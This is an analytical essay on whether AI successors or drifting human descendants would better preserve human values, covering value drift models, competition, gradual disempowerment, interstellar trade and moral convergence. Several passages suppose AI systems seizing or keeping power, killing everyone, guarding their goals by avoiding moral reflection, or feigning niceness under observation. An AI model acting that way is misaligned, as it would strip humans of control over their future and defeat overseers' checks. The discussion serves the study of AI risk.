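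Readers of a 2026 repost of *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* discussed whether human tastes could have been predicted from evolution. Falk Lieder argued that a liking for ice cream or sucralose was predictable, because evolution gives animals rough detectors for useful things such as sugar. Erich Grunewald replied that this doesn't explain poetry, chess, monasticism or philosophy, which would have been almost impossible to foresee. His examples support Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that such outcomes are hard to predict, but they don't show that unpredictable outcomes are bad, because poetry and philosophy are among the things we would most like the future to contain.

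Someone who accepts Hanson's parallel might stop worrying about AI, but they might instead start worrying about human descendants. Carlsmith, in *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*, points out that if human values would drift until the future was worthless to us, anyone who cared about the future would have a reason to control that drift. They could do so without fixing today's opinions for ever, by leaving room for changes people would endorse on reflection.

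Hanson dislikes such control. In his 2012 reply he called its supporters "value totalitarians", although he conceded that their approach deserved to be among the options. In the conversation with Grace, he says he fears a civilisation that keeps its descendants from changing much, never leaves the solar system and slowly decays. He would rather have one that fills a million galaxies with descendants who are very weird by our standards. His preference is no reason to think that those galaxies would contain much that we value.

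### Does deliberate inheritance make the difference?

A commenter on Hanson's review replied that the book's argument was never about change itself. On this view, fun and other valuable things survive because beings who love fun deliberately make more beings who love fun. The commenter compares this to building engines, where most ways of banging iron together don't produce a working engine and random changes to a blueprint will certainly ruin it, but a knowledgeable engineer can improve the design.

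This is a good answer to the claim that the argument counts against all changed descendants, because it limits the argument to those who result from undirected change. But much of the change in human values has been undirected. Nobody planned the sexual revolution, for example. Hanson thinks argument has influenced values only weakly compared with changes in people's circumstances, and that parents have had only modest success in passing on their own values. If most cultural change resembles random changes to the blueprint, the engine comparison counts against our descendants too.

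Cultural change isn't quite random, though. A society that stopped caring for its children would not last long, so selection removes some of the worst ways of living. But it preserves whatever helps a culture survive and spread, which may not be what its members value.

AI developers, by contrast, are at least trying to choose their AIs' values. *Problems with Robin Hanson's Quillette Article On AI* argues that parents may reasonably prefer a child whose genes allow it to grow up valuing friendship over one who could only value large stacks of rocks. Developers may likewise choose their code, training data and measure of success so that an AI will think murder is wrong. Hanson sometimes describes such choices as brainwashing, but Carlsmith replies that creating one person instead of another doesn't brainwash the person who never existed. He adds that the worry is more serious for current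 AI, because training alters a system that already exists.

Parents can pass on values without understanding how a conscience works, because a child's brain already has most of the necessary machinery. AI developers are trying to build new machinery from descriptions of what the human kind does. They make many more deliberate choices than parents do, but the system's aims are still a by-product of training.

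### Biology and shared background

In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, Hanson complains that most people who responded to him assumed future humans would share far more of our values than AIs would, but could not explain why. The most obvious reason is shared biology. Each human generation inherits almost the same genes as the one before, and with them hunger, pain, attachment to children and a dislike of tedium, while AI systems need not have any of these.

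In another conversation that Lantz paraphrases, Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who thinks AI will very likely destroy all value, says he would be mostly fine with a galaxy-wide civilisation that had the values of China in 2000 BC, or of most other past cultures. He attributes this to the way biological humans work. He also expects that an average ancient Greek would see a lot of good in our world after the initial shock.

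Hanson responds that the Greek would dislike how we have abandoned his gods, stopped respecting our family lines and elders, become more promiscuous and self-indulgent, and started talking back to authority. Mowshowitz thinks many of the old norms were only means to an end. In his view, people worshipped Apollo largely for practical benefits and would be content to stop if they learned there were none. Hanson doubts that this applies to most attitudes to marriage, war or death, which people don't hold for practical reasons. Carlsmith also suspects that Hanson overestimates how horrified ancient people would be once they had thought about it.

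Hanson's main answer is that culture can reshape humans so thoroughly that, despite our biology, we are almost as pliable as AIs. He suspects that Yudkowsky and Soares think culture matters little compared with DNA. The evidence supports his view that people can vary greatly, but not his stronger suggestion to Grace that human values could change to any degree over time. Societies have disagreed about whom one may enslave, marry or kill, but Curry and colleagues found none that was indifferent to helping relatives.

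Hanson's own theory of history, if true, is also evidence against unlimited drift in human values. He thinks that farming pushed people towards hierarchy and obedience, and that as we have become richer over the past few centuries, we have partly returned to the values of foragers. In his view, we still live by farmers' values at work, but outside work we favour travel, art, democracy and promiscuity. If he is right, inclinations that farming discouraged for up to ten thousand years, or about four hundred generations, came back once the pressure eased. This is hard to explain unless something other than culture preserved them. The theory is speculative, though, and perhaps any rich society would come to value travel and art.

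Barnett, who is sceptical that AIs would be worse than humans from a utilitarian point of view, compares replacement by AIs with the replacement of one human generation by the next. We know that some people today are utilitarians, but not that their great-grandchildren will be. Utilitarianism hardly existed 500 or 1,000 years ago, so it can't simply be innate. He argues that anyone who objects to giving AIs the future because the AIs' values are unknown should object to future humans on similar grounds. Someone who fears such drift in values enough has reason to care more about keeping the present generation alive than about the survival of the species.

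One reply is that future humans will grow up with human bodies among people who already have values, so they will share much more background with us than an AI would. Some values may also suit any human culture without suiting an AI. Love for infants is an example, since humans are born helpless and need it but software doesn't.

A simple model shows why partial inheritance matters so much. Suppose a being with human moral concepts could hold any of a million values, and humanity now holds 1,000 of them with equal weight, including one you care about. If humanity keeps its values, yours has a weight of 1/1,000. If a successor draws a new set at random, the expected weight of yours is 1/1,000,000. The size of the new set makes no difference, because a larger set is more likely to include your value but gives it less weight.

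Now suppose that a fraction r of the successor's values comes from ours and the rest is random. The expected weight of your value is

r/1,000 + (1 − r)/1,000,000

This is about 600 times as large with r = 0.6 as with r = 0, and about 11 times as large even with r = 0.01. So the two successors aren't equally promising just because, as Barnett observes, both have unknown values. But AI systems also inherit some values from humans through pretraining on human writing, and nobody has measured r for either successor.

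### How much would be left after four hundred generations?

Small changes in values add up over generations. If similarity to our values starts at 100% and falls by 2% of its current level each generation, 0.98^n remains after n generations. If biology permanently fixes a share b of our values and only the rest drifts, b + (1 − b) × 0.98^n remains. At 25 years a generation, n is 40 after 1,000 years and 400 after 10,000.

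| Assumption | After 40 generations | After 400 generations |
|---|---|---|
| Everything drifts | 45% | 0.03% |
| Biology fixes 60% | 78% | 60% |
| Biology fixes 60% until people can edit it, after 10 generations | 51% | 0.04% |
| Everything drifts, but 1% of what has been lost returns each generation | 53% | 33% |

The 2% and the 60% are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on the exact figures. In the long run, the rate of drift hardly matters compared with whether some part of our values stays fixed or tends to come back. Without either, halving the rate to 1% would still leave only 2% similarity after 400 generations. The last row represents the sort of return that Hanson's theory of foragers and farmers describes. If such returns are common, similarity levels off at a third.

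These percentages measure similarity to our values, not how good the future would be. If value is fragile, a future that kept 60% of our values could still be worth very little, because the missing 40% might include something essential. The outcome depends on which values biology fixes. If it preserved hunger and the desire for status but not compassion, our descendants would still be recognisably human, but that would not make their future good.

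### What remains after editing or uploading?

In the third row of the table, the anchor delays the loss by only ten generations. Biology has kept values stable partly because nobody could change it, and genetic engineering would remove that protection. Uploading would weaken biology's influence further, since an uploaded person would not have to eat, age or raise infants.

Hanson is less worried about uploads, which he calls "ems" (short for emulations), than other people are about AI, because he considers uploads far more human than other kinds of AI. He is surely right about uploads that have just been copied. The person who reposted Hanson's 2012 reply points out that developers have to find a way to get values into an AI, whereas an emulation of a human brain already has them. But Hanson also thinks uploads would stay as plastic as humans and might become more so through direct changes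 to their brains.

They would have reasons to make such changes. An uploaded accountant who switched off boredom could do the same work for a subjective century without tiring of it. Parents might remove their children's capacity for severe pain, and perhaps accidentally weaken their sympathy for others in pain. Each edit could seem sensible to the person who made it. Yudkowsky gives boredom as an example of a value whose loss could ruin the future, and here a human descendant would have removed it on purpose.

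On the other hand, uploads could preserve values better than any biological family. A civilisation could store unedited people from the 21st century, wake them every thousand years and ask what they thought of how society had changed. It could also reverse an edit that turned out badly. Uploading could therefore let values drift faster or not at all, depending on what people chose and whether competition left them free to choose it.

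### Does it matter that AI may change faster?

Some of Hanson's readers accept that human values drift but say that AI values would change faster. Hanson replies in his review that cultural change among humans should also become quite fast, and that he doesn't see why we should care about clock time rather than the rate at which the creatures involved experience events. If a civilisation fits a thousand years of experience into a decade, it is not surprising that its values change as much in that decade as ours would in a thousand years.

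The first answer is plausible if he is right that values change in step with the economy. According to Lantz's paraphrase, Hanson estimates that the economy now doubles about every 15 years, and thinks people could still adapt if it doubled every year. At the current rate, there are about 1.7 doublings in a 25-year generation, so the model's 2% drift per generation is about 1.2% per doubling. After a century, 92% of our values would remain at today's growth rate, but only 30% would remain if the economy doubled every year. People alive at the beginning might see most of this change, even if no AI had strange aims. But growth that fast would probably require AI or uploads to do most of the work, so this scenario doesn't describe a future without them.

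Hanson's second answer is right about the final result. A future that has lost 99% of what we value is no better because the loss took ten thousand years. But speed still matters, because slower change gives people time to notice and correct mistakes. This helps only if they still have something to compare themselves with, since they will have changed too. Rapid change would also make people live alongside descendants who shock them, whom most people would otherwise never meet.

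Hanson concedes that older people in a fast-changing human world could not be sure they would be allowed to retire peacefully on their investments. He thinks property rights would be even less likely to survive if a single AI suddenly improved itself and conquered everyone. A commenter on the 2023 post observed that he says little about everyone dying in that scenario. Hanson asks in return how sure we are that fast-changing human descendants wouldn't kill earlier generations. We can't be certain, but children throughout history have had the chance to kill their elderly parents and overwhelmingly have not, while there is no comparable record for powerful AI.

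### Would other people's ideal futures be good for us?

The comparison so far has assumed that humanity has one set of values. In *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith asks what happens if we drop that assumption but keep the claim that value is fragile. He uses "deep atheism" to mean a basic mistrust of nature and intelligence as sources of goodness, which he sees in Yudkowsky's work. Yudkowsky still places some trust in human hearts, but the deeper atheist extends the mistrust to other people's hearts too.

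Carlsmith notes that the argument that value is fragile, as people usually state it, sets no lower limit on the difference in values that would ruin the future. Humans' values also differ. Some of his friends would be happy to see the universe filled with endlessly repeated bliss, or with people in machines that gave them perfect but illusory experiences. Yudkowsky gives both as examples of worthless futures. If Carlsmith's friends would still want these futures on reflection, then from Yudkowsky's point of view the friends are in effect paperclip maximisers.

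Moral theories that agree about everyday life can differ enormously at the extremes. Carlsmith quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who compares them to train lines that share several stations and then end on opposite sides of the map. Utilitarians and religious believers agree that we should give to charity. Taken to extremes, though, utilitarianism might fill the universe with rats on heroin, and religion might fill it with people singing hymns inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone. Classical utilitarians want to maximise happiness minus suffering, while negative utilitarians care only about reducing suffering. The two groups have a lot in common, but the classical utilitarians' ideal universe is full of bliss and the negative utilitarians' might be empty.

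One of the pessimists' explanations of how an AI trained to be nice could go wrong also seems to apply to people. Soares expects the first powerful AIs to have a tangle of conflicting drives, with their eventual aims depending on how they happen to resolve the conflicts. Yudkowsky adds that reality corrects a mind's false beliefs but not its bad goals. Carlsmith observes that human minds are tangled too, and that reality doesn't correct our goals either. Many people mainly want good things for themselves and their families, so even two people with identical characters would have quite different ideal futures.

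Taken far enough, this reasoning leads to the absurd conclusion that you could trust only your present self with the universe, because reading a book or falling in love tomorrow might slightly change your values. Carlsmith doesn't believe this, and he doesn't attribute it to Yudkowsky. He thinks a great many humans would create something far better than paperclips. But he argues that avoiding the absurd conclusion requires weakening one of the assumptions behind it or adding a new one, such as that humans would largely agree after reflection. He describes sufficiently close agreement as a strong and convenient empirical hypothesis that nobody has yet defended.

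The three-goods example suggests where the reasoning goes too far. Suppose Ana gives happiness, freedom and variety weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, while Ben gives them 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. By Ana's standards, Ben's ideal future is 97% as valuable as her own. But if Carla cares only about happiness, her ideal future is worth nothing to Ana, because it contains no freedom or variety. Ana's ideal future still gives Carla 40% of what she wants, because it devotes 40% of its resources to happiness.

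Schwartz and Bardi's results suggest that most people, much like Ana and Ben, rank the same values in somewhat different orders. People who follow a single theory to its conclusion are more like Carla. If so, human descendants with ordinary mixed values could create a future most of us would recognise as good, while a human dictator with a simple theory might do as badly as an AI.

A commenter on Carlsmith's essay disputes the idea that powerful beings with different values are always bad for us. The commenter argues that every new person has values that differ from ours and reduces our share of power, yet few people think they would be better off if the world had 800 million people instead of 8 billion. They suggest that adding AIs needn't be bad for us either, but admit it could end very badly if the AIs were warlike, stayed outside our culture or formed a natural coalition against humans.

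Carlsmith thinks the human case could help us judge AI. If small differences in values between people don't ruin the future, then some AIs with slightly different values might not ruin it either, and pessimists need to explain which differences would. If small differences do ruin it, most human-run futures are also nearly worthless to most of us, and keeping humans in charge protects much less than it seems to.

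## Would competition, bargaining or reflection bring the two sets of values together?

AI systems and human descendants could start with very different values and still produce similar futures, because they would face many of the same pressures. Competition might leave only the values that help their holders spread, whoever held them first. Trade might give each side most of what it wants without changing anyone's values, or careful thought might lead both to the same moral conclusions. Any of these would make the two futures more alike, but both could still be bad.

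### What competition selects for

In *Can goodness compete?*, a July 2025 talk, Carlsmith describes an old worry about the long-run future. Power wins competitions, and power isn't the same as goodness. Anyone who gives up some goodness for more power is therefore more likely to win, and with enough competition goodness disappears.

He distinguishes this from the worry that people will lose their jobs. He is confident that biological humans will eventually be unable to compete with AI at almost any kind of work. But when parents hire a security guard, the guard does the work and the parents' care for their children directs it. Similarly, AI systems might do all the world's work, and human values would still shape the future unless those values were themselves a handicap.

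This depends on the strategy-stealing assumption, which Carlsmith takes from Christiano. Under this assumption, agents with good values have no built-in disadvantage, because they can copy whatever their rivals do. A utilitarian competing with a paperclip maximiser can build the same weapons and seize the same stars. Their actions need to differ only at the end, when one makes happy beings and the other makes paperclips. If they are wasting resources on an arms race, both would gain from an agreement to stop.

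The assumption may fail against what Carlsmith calls locusts, agents that want to consume resources as fast as possible and have no further use for them. A locust might burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. Neither the utilitarian nor the paperclip maximiser would do that, since both want to use the galaxy for something. They also couldn't persuade the locust to stop, because it wants to burn galaxies.

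A simple model shows how small differences in reinvestment compound. Suppose two lineages start with equal resources, and in every round each doubles whatever it reinvests. One reinvests everything. The other first uses a fixed share of its resources for something it enjoys, such as music or paperclips, and reinvests the rest. The table shows the second lineage's final share of the total.

| Spent each round | After 10 rounds | After 50 rounds | After 100 rounds |
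|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 50% | 49% | 48% |
| 1% | 47% | 38% | 27% |
| 5% | 37% | 7% | 0.6% |

A hundred rounds is about right, since going from humanity's current energy use to the output of 20 billion galaxies would take a little over a hundred doublings.

Competition penalises AIs for spending resources on anything that doesn't help them compete, whether that is music or paperclips. An AI that kept stopping to make paperclips would fall behind, so competition could remove some of the single-minded maximisers that pessimists fear. But this is no improvement if their replacements pursue only growth.

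Either lineage could avoid most of the loss by waiting to enjoy its resources until there was nothing left to claim. Waiting would be much easier for software than for biological humans, who can't put off eating, sleeping and raising children for a billion years. Carlsmith lists other possible handicaps for good agents, who may refuse to lie or steal, stop to think about whether their strategy is causing suffering, or have frail biological humans to protect. An AI that had learned scruples from human writing would share some of these handicaps, so competition would be hardest on whichever successors had stayed most like us.

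Human descendants might respond by changing themselves. *Technology will destroy human nature* (2012) compares them to Spiegelman's monster, a short strand of RNA that evolved when the biologist Sol Spiegelman repeatedly copied a virus's RNA in test tubes. The RNA no longer needed to infect anything, so strands that lost the unnecessary parts were copied faster and crowded out the original. As technology loosens the constraints on human life, people will likewise be tempted to shed traits they no longer need, as an uploaded accountant might by switching off boredom. Those who refuse may lose to those who don't.

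A world of locusts might still have some value. Carlsmith argues that locusts would probably be very intelligent, because they would have to build spaceships, and that they would be conscious if any mind that can model itself is conscious. Constant rivalry might also produce something as varied as an ecosystem. He is less hopeful about beauty, because missiles and factories are efficient without being very beautiful, and about love, because cooperating out of self-interest gives nobody a reason to be kind to the weak. He concludes that such a world might be all right, but could easily be bad enough that we shouldn't simply let it happen.

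Locusts might not win, though. A commenter on Carlsmith's *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete* thinks defenders are about 80% likely to have the advantage in space, because distances are so great that whoever reaches some resources first could hold them with little effort. The commenter therefore expects unchecked locusts to reduce the future's value by only about 20%. One difficulty is that the most efficient structures might also be the easiest to hit. Another is vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in empty space that would destroy everything it reached. The commenter thinks there is about a 40% chance that advanced agents could trigger it.

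One remedy is to stop anyone from creating locusts, or to stop locusts from growing. Carlsmith thinks the best futures would need a lot of this, but he finds it frightening, and compares it to the Greek god Cronus eating his children so that none could overthrow him. A power that could suppress every dangerous rival could also suppress experiment, growth and dissent. Such a power would protect human values only if it held them, so it would still matter whether AI systems or human descendants were in charge.

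### Institutions that no longer need people

Human values could also lose their influence even if no AI tries to seize power. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well today. They attribute this partly to deliberate choices, such as how people vote and what they buy, but more to the fact that these institutions couldn't run without human workers, citizens and audiences. Nobody has seen how these institutions would behave if they could run without people.

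Someone in a rich country can buy coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas want to earn money, and because the customer has earned some. About 60% of American GDP pays for labour, and consumer spending is about 70% of GDP. If AI did the work, most people would lose their main source of income, and firms would have less reason to make what people want. In the milder version of this future, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people grow richer while their share of the economy shrinks towards zero. Most economic activity eventually goes into vast calculations that serve no human purpose. In the harsher version, absolute disempowerment, AI systems bid up the price of land and energy until people can't afford necessities.

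Governments have needed taxpayers and soldiers, which has given even dictators a reason to educate people and keep them reasonably content. A government funded by taxes on AI profits would have much less reason to do so.

Ideas have also depended on people, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to die out with them. Once AI systems can invent ideas and pass them to each other, an idea could spread even if it harmed every human it affected. Kulveit and colleagues see a small early example in Sydney, the Bing chatbot's hostile persona. People posted their conversations with Sydney online, the posts ended up in the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting can now make models from other companies behave like it.

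If this is right, good values in each AI and each owner might not be enough. Even if every AI obeyed a decent person, firms and governments would still hand over more and more decisions to AI, because those that held back would fall behind. Voters could try to stop this, but the firms that profited could spend their growing wealth on changing laws and opinions. The resulting civilisation might look much like one that AI systems had seized, even if human descendants still legally owned it.

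The argument shows that one important support for human interests would disappear, but not that the others would fail. Oil states are a partial test, since they depend less on their citizens' work. Norway has shared its oil wealth widely, while most people in Equatorial Guinea have stayed poor. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, so a great deal may depend on how well institutions serve people before they stop needing people's work. People would also have longer to protect themselves if technological progress stalled while they still did much of the work. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that scenarios of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted progress.

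### Trading instead of agreeing

Agents with different aims don't have to agree, and they may be able to trade instead of fighting. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), the sequel to *No Easy Eutopia*, gives the example of a multimillionaire who wants every Roman coin that shows Julius Caesar. He could get most of them with a tiny fraction of the world's wealth, because most collectors would rather have his money.

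Human descendants might do something similar in a universe that AI systems mostly controlled. Suppose nearby stars with habitable planets supply 1 unit of energy and the rest of the reachable universe supplies 99. The AIs own 98% of each region and the humans own 2%. The AIs want energy for computing and don't care where it comes from. The humans would get 90% of what they want from owning all the nearby stars, and the other 10% from owning everything else. They offer the AIs 1.5 units of distant energy for the AIs' 0.98 units of nearby energy.

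| | Humans own (near, far) | Humans get | AIs own (near, far) | AIs get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the trade | 0.02, 1.98 | 2% of what they want | 0.98, 97.02 | 98% of what they want |
| After the trade | 1, 0.48 | 90% | 0, 98.52 | 98.5% |

The humans now have nearly everything they want with about 1.5% of the universe, and the AIs are slightly better off as well.

Human descendants who disagreed could make the same kind of bargain. Forethought imagines that most people want a common-sense utopia and take the Milky Way, while a group of total utilitarians takes all the other galaxies. A minority that cared about digital minds could pay an indifferent majority to treat those minds well. Sometimes both sides can use the same resources. If one group values only bliss and another mainly wisdom, they can create beings who are both blissful and wise. A comment in the *Better futures discussion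 thread with Fin Moorhouse* raises the possibility of a deal between people who think a great future must have recognisably human values and people who think it must be radically different.

Trade achieves much less when both sides want the same thing. If the humans in the example valued every unit of energy equally, wherever it was, they would have no reason to swap and would be left with 2%. Similar values can even make trade harder. Forethought describes two people who agree that worship matters enormously but worship different gods. Each would probably gain more from a deal with an environmentalist than with the other, because nobody can worship both gods at once. An AI that wanted habitable planets for slightly the wrong kind of inhabitant might therefore be harder to bargain with than one that wanted only cold rock.

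Wealth could put more people in this position, since the very rich would spend most of what they had on whichever desire was hardest to satisfy. That might be a desire to help others or to have more shrines to themselves. Forethought estimates that billionaires today give away about 6% of the income their wealth could produce. A bargain struck while modest things still satisfied most people could turn out very differently from one struck later.

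Both sides would also have to keep any such bargain. Forethought expects superintelligent AI to make unbreakable contracts possible, which would remove one of the main obstacles to trade. But the example doesn't explain why AIs with 98% of everything don't take the other 2%. They might respect property, or they might stand to lose more from a war than they would gain, but humans with no military power of their own couldn't be sure of either.

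Threats are another danger. Suppose Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat many animals unless Bob hands over his resources. If he gives in, he loses them, and if he refuses, she may carry out the threat. On views that give extra weight to suffering, a small number of carried-out threats could ruin the future. If a unit of misery counts a hundred times as much as a unit of happiness, spending 1% of all resources on carrying out threats would cancel all the good that the other 99% produced. Forethought thinks people who hold the correct moral view may be less willing to make threats, and could lose most of their resources to people who do make them.

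Finally, bargaining requires someone who holds human values and has something to offer. An AI takeover that killed everyone would leave no such person. A human dictatorship could have a similar effect, since the fewer people hold power, the less likely it is that any of them cares about a particular good. Majority rule can also prevent a bargain, if most people vote to ban something that matters little to them and a great deal to a few.

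### Would careful thought lead to the same place?

Reflection might remove the differences in values that trade works around. In an essay, Forethought asks whether most people, in good conditions, would come to understand what makes a future good and be strongly motivated to pursue it. A surprising number of people who commented on drafts thought most people would, and even expected a global dictator to have a good chance of working out what was best and doing it.

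Forethought considers two reasons for this optimism and finds both weak. One is that people already agree that health, wealth and freedom are good. But these are useful for almost any purpose, and the agreement may end once everyone has plenty of them. Similarly, two people who set off from the same spot in slightly different directions will still be close together after ten metres, but far apart after a hundred miles.

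The other reason is that moral views seem to have improved over the past few centuries. But if the Soviet Union had won the Cold War, people might now see quite different values as moral progress. Much of the improvement also came about because oppressed groups protested on their own behalf. Chickens can't protest, and digital servants wouldn't if their makers had designed them never to complain.

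The best case for convergence assumes moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. If careful thought can discover these truths, a superintelligent AI and a greatly enhanced human might both find them. Philosophers disagree about whether this would motivate either of them to act morally. Internalists say that believing an act is wrong gives you at least some motive to avoid it, while externalists say you could believe it and have no such motive.

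If externalism is right, an AI could know the moral truth and not care. This fits the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom defended in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). A paperclip maximiser that understood ethics perfectly could use that knowledge to predict and manipulate ethical people. Internalism gives more reason for hope, because an AI that sincerely believed making paperclips was wrong would have some motive to stop. But its other motives might be stronger. If it foresaw that moral beliefs would give it such a motive, it might also avoid thinking about ethics to protect its current aim.

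Humans could evade the truth in much the same way. Forethought suggests that this may be why people dislike lectures about their duty to give to charity. It also gives the example of someone who buys their partner a birthday present despite suspecting that, after years of ethical reflection, they would no longer give their partner's interests special weight. People might also choose AI advisers who never question their outlook, just as politicians choose advisers who share theirs.

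Moral discoveries change behaviour most reliably in someone who wants to do what is right, whatever that turns out to be. Some people have this desire. An AI might pick it up from human writing, but skill at moral reasoning wouldn't guarantee that it did.

Even if AIs and humans all found the moral truth and acted on it, humans might not recognise the result as valuable. Forethought thinks that the correct moral view, if there is one, would probably strike most people as very weird or even alien.

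Anti-realists deny that there are moral truths independent of anyone's attitudes. They can still say that a good future is one we would want on reflection, but then it matters whether different people would want the same things on reflection. Forethought doubts that they would, because reflection leaves too many questions open. Two people who both became classical utilitarians would still have to agree about what happiness is, which kinds of brain or machine produce it most efficiently, and which experiences are best, including some that nobody has ever had. They may also differ over how to reflect, such as how much to trust intuitions that contradict a simple theory.

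This gives human descendants some advantage, since people who start with similar values may stay closer to each other than to an AI that starts with different ones. The advantage is smaller if AIs begin with concerns they learned from us, or if our descendants edit their own minds. People whose disagreements stayed as small as Ana and Ben's would have little to fear from each other's ideal futures.

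### Did evolution give humans a good starting point?

According to evolutionary debunking arguments, natural selection shaped our values without regard to whether they were correct, so we aren't justified in holding them. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, give the example of finding out that someone gave you a pill to make you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia. The belief might be true, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it.

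These arguments are very controversial. But if moral realism is true and one of them succeeds against all our values, human descendants start with no advantage in finding the moral truth. AI systems wouldn't necessarily do better, because training a model to please human judges isn't a search for moral truth either.

The philosopher Sharon Street takes the debunking argument as a reason to give up realism for constructivism, which holds that moral facts depend on the attitudes of the creatures who make moral judgements. On this view, if evolution had given us different attitudes, the moral facts would have been different. They might also be different for an AI whose training had given it attitudes unlike ours, so humans and the AI could both reason perfectly and never agree.

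Debunking arguments could lead an AI and humans to different values even if they started with the same ones. Dale and Saad consider an AI that learns to reject favouritism towards our own species because it grew out of tribal instincts. The AI might then reject everything else that grew out of those instincts, perhaps including the importance of friends and family. Most people who heard the same argument would probably still love their children. Hiding such arguments from the AI during training is risky, because a capable system would probably come across them or work them out later, and its values might then change while it was in use.

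Reflection might not have to persuade everyone. Forethought thinks the most likely way to reach a mostly great future is for a minority, at least one person in a million when weighted by power, to arrive at the right values and then trade with everyone else. Partly because of arguments like this, MacAskill raised his estimate of the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, from less than 1% of what it could be to between 5% and 10%. The same could happen in an AI-run civilisation if some of its AIs or remaining humans cared about what was right and had something to trade.

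## Could a future with unfamiliar values still be good?

If AI systems take over, never come to share our values, and leave nobody to bargain on our behalf, their civilisation might still contain something worthwhile. In an interview, Yudkowsky described a valuable future as one with conscious beings who care about each other and have fun. On some moral views, satisfied preferences alone would be enough. Others also require variety, or aims we could respect.

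### Four strange civilisations

Barnett's conscious paperclip makers are happy and get what they want, but their happiness may not last, because their goal is to make paperclips rather than to be happy. If they invented a machine that made paperclips slightly faster but felt nothing, they would have a reason to replace themselves with it. Someone who wants a luxury watch would not agree to be replaced, because she wants to be there to wear it. The paperclip makers' civilisation would stay valuable only if they also wanted to keep having experiences, or if feelings happened to help them make paperclips.

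A civilisation could compose music and carve asteroids into sculptures without anyone in it feeling anything. Soares describes a version in which an AI kills everyone and fills galaxy after galaxy with puppet shows, where vaguely human figures perform strange dances that satisfy drives left over from the AI's training. The puppets' speeches are all different, but there is no audience. The AI never had feelings, and it took itself apart long ago because unfeeling machines could put on more shows. This future is complex and varied, but Soares thinks it is worthless.

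A few philosophers might disagree. G. E. Moore argued in 1903 that a beautiful world would be better than an ugly one even if nobody ever saw either, but he thought unseen beauty had negligible value compared with someone's enjoyment of it. Preference utilitarians might count the AI's satisfied drives, but they would have to explain why those count when a thermostat's "desire" for 20 degrees does not.

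A third civilisation is conscious and blissful but endlessly repetitive. A hedonistic utilitarian would not object to it, but most people would find it a terrible waste. How bad it is may depend on whether the repetition occurs within each life or only between lives. A being that relives one perfect afternoon for a billion years never learns anything or makes a new friend. If a trillion beings instead each live one long and varied life, and those lives are identical, none of them misses out on anything, and the only loss is that the universe contains fewer kinds of life than it could.

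AI systems might avoid such repetition because they need something like boredom to work at all. A language model that has repeated a word a few times becomes more likely to repeat it again, so a useful agent needs some way to detect when it is stuck. But an AI with no problems left to solve might stop looking for anything new, like Yudkowsky's efficient diner, who settles on one restaurant.

Suppose humans will die out, but we can decide now whether intelligent octopuses later develop science, music and art or Earth never has another civilisation. Anyone who would give up even a little to get the octopus civilisation thinks that a future without human descendants can have some value. One objection is that human values would disappear with humans, so nothing afterwards could be valuable by human standards. But we are making the judgement now, and people often care about what happens after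 their deaths.

A better objection is that we might not admire much of what octopuses wanted. Most octopuses are solitary, and a mother usually dies around the time her eggs hatch. Their intelligent descendants might have no friendship or parental love, which would matter a great deal to anyone who thinks a good future needs relationships.

Ancestry seems less important than whether a civilisation lives and loves much as we do. Our own descendants might upload themselves and later decide to have bodies again, built with something other than DNA. If they still lived and loved much as we do, few people would say their future had lost its worth because they no longer had DNA. An octopus civilisation that was just as similar to ours would differ from theirs only in where it came from.

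### Which AIs would be good successors?

An AI could be a moral patient and still have aims that would ruin the future, just as we can care about an octopus's welfare without wanting octopuses to run the world. Christiano made a similar distinction in 2018, when he asked which unaligned AIs would be good successors. *Philosophical Cyborg (Part 2)...or, The Good Successor*, a 2023 commentary written partly with GPT-4, reports his concern that too much sympathy for AIs could distract people from building ones that share our values.

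Christiano thinks people who would welcome any AI successor think of AIs as our children. They accept that a paperclip maximiser would be a bad successor, but they don't expect a real AI to have such a dull goal. He finds it just as realistic to compare AIs to the companies we create. We might get an automated PepsiCo spreading through space and maximising some strange kind of profit, rather than automated children making some strange kind of art.

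In the 80,000 Hours interview *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*, Christiano explains how humans might hand control to AI systems that may have different goals. If it is easy to train AI systems to make profits, or to get users to click a button that says the AI did well, competition will push people to use those systems. The world will then be increasingly optimised for profits and clicks. He expects this to be hard to reverse, because agents with a goal tend to entrench themselves.

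The comparison with a company has limits. An AI might have feelings, unlike PepsiCo. PepsiCo also has to obey the law and sell drinks that people like. An automated PepsiCo with no customers left would be worse than the real one, because its profits would no longer depend on pleasing people.

Christiano gives a deliberately far-fetched example of an unaligned AI that might be a good successor. Developers simulate a planet like Earth, restarting as often as necessary, until evolution produces a civilisation slightly less advanced than ours. They then show its members the real world and hand it over to them. These people are unaligned AIs, since nobody tried to give them our aims. They might live a thousand times faster than we do, so they would soon overtake us. They would also find it easier than we would to control any AI they built, because it wouldn't think much faster than they did.

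Before handing over the world, the developers would check whether the simulated people were "nice". Under Christiano's test, which is based on the golden rule, they are nice if, in our position, they would give a simulated civilisation the same chance instead of risking extinction. If enough civilisations followed this policy, those that couldn't align their own AIs would leave their worlds to others who would have done the same for them. We might be living in such a simulation, in which case our choice could affect whether someone lets us out.

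The test is hard to carry out. A civilisation that would hand its world to anyone would fail the test, because it might choose a cruel successor. The developers therefore have to predict whom the simulated people would trust, whom those people would trust, and so on. The simulated people might also guess that someone was watching and pretend to be nice. Critics think predicting an alien society this well could be as difficult as aligning an AI. Christiano is more hopeful, because anyone who could rerun evolution could observe the simulated people in a huge range of situations. But each rerun might contain real famines and wars, so the search for a kind successor could cause enormous suffering.

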